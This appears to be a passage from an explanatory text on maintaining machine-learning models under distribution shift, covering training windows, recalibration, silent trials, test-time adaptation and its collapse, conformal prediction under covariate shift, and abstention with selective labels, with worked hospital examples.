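A retrained model can learn from all past data or only from a recent window. Old data reduces random error but may describe a world that no longer exists. For instance, a hospital might estimate the current rate of a disease from its last k months of records, with n patients a month. If the rate is near p and rises by d each month, the typical error is about

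√[p(1 − p)/(nk) + (d(k − 1)/2)²].

The first term is sampling error, and the second comes from averaging over months when the rate was lower. With p = 10%, d = 0.5 points and 100 patients a month, the error is 3.0 points for a one-month window, 1.7 for five months and 5.8 for two years. With 10,000 patients a month, a one-month window has the smallest error.

The newest data is not always the most useful. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models trained on single years of Hong Kong hospital data and tested on patients from 2018. Models trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852 and those trained on 2017 data had an AUC of 0.878, but those trained on 2013 data did slightly better, at 0.881.

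Developers can weight the data or combine several training windows instead of choosing one. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a weighting scheme that ranges from counting all data equally to using only the latest. *Comparing training window selection methods for prediction in non‐stationary time series* found that averaging the predictions of models trained on several windows generally worked better than using one window, and that more complex ways of combining them added little. After an abrupt change, there may be too little new data to retrain, and *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) provides a test of whether enough has arrived.

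### Recalibration

Recalibration is the cheapest update because it leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities. The simplest version estimates one number, a, from new labels:

new log-odds = old log-odds + a.

Adding a constant to the model's log-odds multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the correction for label shift does. A second version also multiplies the old log-odds by a number b, which corrects probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough.

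Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured how many new labels each kind of update needs. Their model used 14 survey answers from US high school students in 2015 to estimate the probability that a student had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. When they applied it to four later surveys, its AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but in 2017 the actual rate of reported attempts was only 82.5% of the predicted rate. The correction for that year, a = −0.27, lowers a predicted risk of 10% to 7.8%.

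With 250 new labels, a typical sample contained only 19 to 27 reported attempts. Refitting the whole model on so few cases lowered its AUC by about 0.04. Adjusting only *a* gave better results than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 labels, the adjustment met the study's standard for accurate probabilities in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. In 2021 the old probabilities were still accurate, and updating them mostly added noise.

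Applying the same correction to everyone fails when risk has changed for only some people. Under the broader definition of the disease in the hospital example, the true risk rose from 7% to 18% for younger patients and stayed at 40% for older ones. Multiplying everyone's odds by 2.5 would match the new overall rate of 20%, but would give a risk of 15% for younger patients and 63% for older ones. Multiplying all the odds by the same number also can't improve the model's ranking of people by risk. In Rahman and Tabassum's loan data, yearly recalibration left the AUC at 0.608.

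### Silent trials

Before releasing a new or updated model, a hospital can run it on live data without showing anyone the predictions. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) did this at Stanford with 12 models that predict laboratory results. A model ran whenever a clinician clicked a particular button in the record system, and the software later matched each prediction to the actual result. The models' performance on live data differed from the estimates based on past data.

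Such trials reveal problems that don't show up in old records. Researchers usually train models on data that has gone through several processing steps, but the live system supplies data in a different form. They may also have excluded patients based on information that wasn't yet available when the prediction was due. Because staff don't see the predictions, the new model, unlike the sepsis warning, can't prevent the outcomes it predicts. But if an older model is still guiding care, its effects remain in the data.

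### Adapting without labels

The best-known method of test-time adaptation, which needs no labels, is TENT. Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2021. It works on networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the values a passing through each internal channel:

output = s × (a − μ)/σ + b.

The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training data. If fog makes every photo paler, the values shift and the old μ and σ no longer fit. TENT replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. It then adjusts s and b slightly to reduce the average entropy of the predictions,

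−Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is high when the model is unsure and zero when it gives one class a probability of 100%, so this step makes the model more confident.

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested TENT on CIFAR-10 photos with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, in batches of 200.

| Severity of corruption | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | TENT |
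|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (worst) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

On average TENT gained 13.3 points, but replacing μ and σ alone gained 12.2, so reducing entropy added only about one point. TENT lowered accuracy in a few of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mostly mild changes such as slight fog, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

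### Why adaptation can collapse

Low entropy doesn't mean that predictions are correct. A model that calls every photo a frog with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. When a wrong prediction is already fairly confident, TENT makes it more so, and later updates build on the error. Over a long stream, the model may end up assigning almost everything to a few classes, which researchers call collapse. (Model collapse in generative models is a different process.)

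The results also depend on the makeup and size of each batch. If all 200 photos show ships, μ reflects the ships as well as the fog, and subtracting it removes some of what identifies a ship. An unbalanced batch causes a milder version of this problem, and a batch of one photo gives very little information about how the data has shifted.

Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse when they ran TENT on CIFAR-10 for 256 batches without a reset, using six corruptions at the highest severity. But that stream was too short to reach even the first reset under a standard safeguard, which restores the original model about every 1,000 batches. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, and they appear in mixed order in its test set.

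Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) used harder tests in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. In one test, called CCC, each corruption slowly fades as another appears. Another repeats four corruptions 20 times, each severe enough that the original model is less than 10% accurate. A reset at fixed intervals may come too late to prevent collapse, or so early that it discards useful adaptation.

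Lim and colleagues instead reset when predictions become unusually concentrated. They average the model's raw scores over a batch, convert the averages to probabilities p̂_c and calculate

C = Σ p̂_c log p̂_c.

With ten equally likely classes, C is −2.30. If one class has 90% and the others share the rest equally, C rises to −0.54. The method resets when C exceeds its own running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where damage tends to begin, and more of them the further C is above the average. On the hardest version of CCC, the method improved on the best earlier one by 44%. But a sudden run of ship images could also raise C, even if the model were classifying them correctly.

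### Single inputs and time limits

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, avoid batch statistics. Before deployment, their method uses the model's final layer to calculate an ideal position for each class in the network's feature space. During use, it learns only from inputs whose features are near the ideal position of their predicted class, and moves those features closer to it. It also stores one recent input per predicted class and regularly classifies the stored inputs again. If too many get the same label, it restores the original model. Because this check uses the stored inputs, a long run of one class doesn't trigger a reset by itself.

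The new method averaged 49.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photos, when given one photo at a time in random order. The best earlier method averaged 46.9% and TENT 24.1%. On foggy photos, the new method reached 59.0% and TENT 1.5%. Some recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs on foggy photos, while the new one never did.

Adaptation also takes time. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, compared nine methods on ImageNet-C under hard deadlines, penalties for slow answers and limits on total computing time. The method that most often won without time limits lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons. If photos arrive at a fixed rate and the system can process only a share v of them, adaptation helps only if

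accuracy on processed photos > accuracy without adaptation / v.

If a model is 40% accurate without adaptation, an adaptation method so slow that it processes only half the photos would have to be more than 80% accurate on those to improve overall accuracy.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Developers can report how uncertain a model's predictions are instead of changing them. Conformal prediction, which works with any model, turns each prediction into a set of values that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

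For example, a hospital might predict how many days each patient will stay. It calculates the prediction error for 999 past patients whom it did not use for training, then sorts the errors. If the 900th smallest is two days, the set for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus two days. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the past ones, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 900 smallest. The proof requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The 90% probability is an average over patients and over the possible samples of past patients.

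Covariate shift breaks conformal prediction's coverage guarantee. Suppose a margin of two days covers 95% of younger patients but only 45% of older ones. It then covers 90% of patients at the original hospital, where one in ten is older, but only 70% at the clinic, where half are. Weighted conformal prediction weights past patients by the density ratio, then finds the margin that covers 90% of the weighted total. If a margin of five days covers all younger patients and 80% of older ones, the weighted method chooses five days, and coverage at the clinic returns to 90%.

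Very large weights make this unreliable, as they do for error estimates. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, clip the weights while they are estimating the density ratio, not afterwards. They then estimate how much of the target population the limit leaves out,

1 − average clipped weight in the source,

and aim for higher coverage to make up for it. Suppose a certain kind of patient makes up 0.01% of the hospital's patients and 2% of the clinic's, which gives a weight of 200. A limit of 20 leaves out 1.8% of the clinic's patients, so the hospital would aim for about 92% coverage instead of 90%.

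Wang and Goel proved that, with enough data, their guarantee holds with high probability for a team's particular past cases, not only on average over possible samples. Their method gave more stable coverage than ordinary weighting on artificial data and wildlife photos. It still assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed.

### Adjusting coverage as labels arrive

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021 that needs no assumption about the type of shift, but does need labels. It changes the miss rate α(t) that it uses to build each set:

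α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, err(t) is 1 if the latest set missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of the steps. A miss makes the next set wider and a success makes it slightly narrower. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, the first six cases might go like this:

| Case | α(t) | Result | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Covered | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | Covered | 11% |
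| 3 | 11% | Missed | 6.5% |
| 4 | 6.5% | Missed | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | Missed | −2.5% |
| 6 | −2.5% | Covered | −2% |

When α(t) is below zero, the set includes every possible value, so it can't miss. When α(t) is above 100%, the set is empty and always misses. These two limits keep α(t) between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average miss rate = α + (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The last term shrinks as T grows. In the example, the miss rate over 1,000 cases must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, whatever happens to the data.

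This guarantee holds on average over time, not for each case. If one patient in ten is older, the method could miss every older patient, cover every younger one, and still reach its target. With a larger γ, the method reacts faster to a shift, but its sets vary more from case to case. If labels arrive late, the sets stay too narrow until the misses become known.

### Abstention and its missing labels

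A model can also abstain and leave the decision to a person or a simpler rule. For example, a hospital could act on a diagnosis only when the prediction set contains a single answer. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so single-answer sets can be wrong more than 10% of the time. If half of all sets contain both "sick" and "healthy", those sets always include the right answer, so all the errors fall in the other half, where the error rate can be 20%.

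Shift can also overload the doctors who see the patients a model refers. If the model refers every older patient, it refers 10% of patients at the original hospital and 50% at the clinic. When no doctor is free, a simple rule based on a few reliable measurements may be safer than the model, but the hospital has to test that rule on the new patients too.

Abstention can create selective labels. Suppose a model handles 800 of 1,000 patients itself and refers the other 200, and only the referred patients get a test that reveals the true diagnosis. If the model's best guess would be wrong for 30% of the referred patients and 5% of the others, the hospital can measure only the 30% error rate. Recalibrating the model on those labels could distort its probabilities for the patients it doesn't refer, and the hospital couldn't use the labels to detect a rise in confident errors.

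As with the lender's random approvals, the hospital can fix this by testing a random 5% of the patients the model handles itself. The 40 extra tests would find about two errors, so the weighted total is 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 errors, or 10% of all patients. One round finds too few errors for a precise estimate, but the hospital can combine several rounds and use the same labels to recalibrate the model and adjust its prediction sets.
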